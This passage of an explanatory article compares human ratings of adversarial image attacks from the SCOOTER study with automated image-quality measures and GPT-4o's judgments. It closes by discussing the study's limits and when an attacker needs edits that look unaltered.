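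Each attack left typical traces. NCF often spread strong colours over the whole picture, and cAdv added coloured patches. DiffAttack made textures too smooth and damaged written text, while AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds.

Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble their sources, usually with an abstract version of the main object against a sparse background. They tested each attack's successful images on four ordinary classifiers, and 53% of ACA's fooled all four, compared with 17% of DiffAttack's and at most 5% for the rest. ACA's high transfer rate may reflect the loss of content rather than weaknesses shared by all classifiers.

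### Why automated measures preferred the least convincing attack

Fazlija and colleagues also scored the attacks with eight automated measures of image quality and added up the rankings. NCF came first with 31 of 40 possible points, although people found its images the least convincing, and AdvPP, whose images people found the most convincing, came fifth with 17.

Most of the eight measures compare whole sets of images. The best known, the Fréchet distance, uses a network to turn every image into a list of features. It then calculates the mean $m$ and the covariance $S$ of the features in each set:

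$$\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(S_1+S_2-2(S_1S_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID is the same calculation with features from an older network. The next table shows the Fréchet distance, the kernel distance, and ratings from the AI model GPT-4o. Lower distances are better. The number of images depends on each attack's success rate.

| Attack | Images, about | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | People's rating | GPT-4o's rating | Judged altered by GPT-4o |
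|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |
| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 0.074 | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Hue-shift attack | 422 | 1,329 | 0.041 | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 | −0.52 | +0.50 | 29.5% |

Apart from cAdv, the Fréchet distance rises steadily as the number of images falls. An attack contributed more images if it fooled the network more often, which probably explains much of NCF's lead. The real photographs cover almost 1,000 classes, usually with three pictures of each. NCF succeeded on nearly all the photographs, so its set contains the same mixture of animals, vehicles and furniture. AdvPP's 241 images can't represent most of those classes, so its set would differ from the real one even if every image were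 perfect. A covariance estimated from so few images is also unreliable, which tends to increase the distance further.

The kernel distance depends much less on the size of the set. It ranks the hue-shift attack and AdvPP first, the same two attacks that people rated best, but it still ranks NCF above ACA and DiffAttack. Recolouring leaves every object and outline in place, and DINOv2, the network that supplied the features, was trained on pictures with randomly altered colours. DINOv2 therefore responds weakly to the changes that people noticed most.

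Many papers on face attacks also use FID to show that their images look realistic. Comparing attacks on the same photographs avoids unequal sets, but FID can still miss a change that every viewer would see.

Other measures compare each edited image with its original. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of these, including LPIPS, which several diffusion attacks use to limit their changes. The best, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings for the hue-shift attack, but less than 0.3 for the other attacks and close to zero for cAdv. The weak correlation is partly to be expected, because these measures capture faithfulness to the original, which SCOOTER's participants did not see beside the edited version.

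### Model judges

GPT-4o rated every image on the same scale, with instructions based on those for the participants. At 2025 prices, it could rate 2,966 images for about $4.90, while a SCOOTER study costs about £215. It classified 95.8% of the real photographs as real and usually classified images from the colour attacks and DiffAttack as altered. But it classified only 29% of AdvPP's images as altered, and its average rating for them was +0.50, compared with −0.52 from people.

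GPT-4o's "altered" label is therefore fairly trustworthy, because it rarely gives that label to a real photograph. When it labels an image "real", that is only weak evidence that the image is unedited, especially for diffusion attacks that make subtle changes. MIRAGE's realism scores come from two models of this kind, so people might reject many of the images those models accepted.

A model judge is more useful when its ratings of altered images are compared with its ratings of real photographs. GPT-4o gave real photographs an average of 1.81, 1.31 points higher than AdvPP's images. The difference in people's ratings was 1.11. GPT-4o rated the altered images lower, but often not low enough to classify them as altered. Reporting only the share of images a model accepts as real would not show this difference.

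### What SCOOTER leaves out

SCOOTER's definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires the label to stay the same, but nobody labeled the edited images in the experiments. In some of the successes in the first SCOOTER table, most likely among ACA's, the edit may therefore have changed the object and the classifier may have labeled it correctly. The images are published, so another group of participants could easily check this by naming the object in each one.

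The study also includes no attacks that edit attributes with a GAN or that change a named facial attribute, so its results may not apply to edits such as adding glasses with StyleGAN.

Attacking a robust network probably made the images look worse. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that fooling such a network may require more obvious changes. They found almost no link between an image's rating and the number of other networks it fooled, and they suggest that their findings don't depend on the target. But every image in that comparison was optimized against the same robust network or selected because it fooled that network, so the comparison can't show what the attacks would have produced against an ordinary classifier.

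Participants were also unusually alert. They were recruited through an advertisement about how good they were at detecting modified images, shown in the instructions what to look for, and rewarded on a leaderboard for correct answers. Somebody scrolling through photographs or checking a queue of applications would probably notice less.

### Does an attacker need an unaltered look?

Dunn and colleagues count any image with a recognisable class as a possible adversarial example, even if it looks unrealistic. Fazlija and colleagues require an adversarial example to look as unaltered as a real photograph. The appropriate standard depends on who will see the image and what they would do about it.

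If a photograph goes straight into an automated identity check, nobody may see its strange colours. If an officer reviews it, visible damage could lead to a rejection, but an ordinary-looking change such as dyed hair gives no reason for suspicion. On social media, even an obvious edit may not hurt the attacker. SCOOTER's instructions count an Instagram filter as a modification, but millions of people post filtered photographs without anyone objecting.

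The label matters most to a researcher testing a classifier. A greyscale photograph of a dog would fail SCOOTER, but a classifier that identifies the dog as a boat has still made an error. Realism helps show whether such a picture is likely to come up in ordinary use.

A person can also change their appearance before the photograph is taken, for example by dyeing their hair. The photograph is then unedited and would pass any test for signs of editing, so the only remaining check is whether people still recognise the person.
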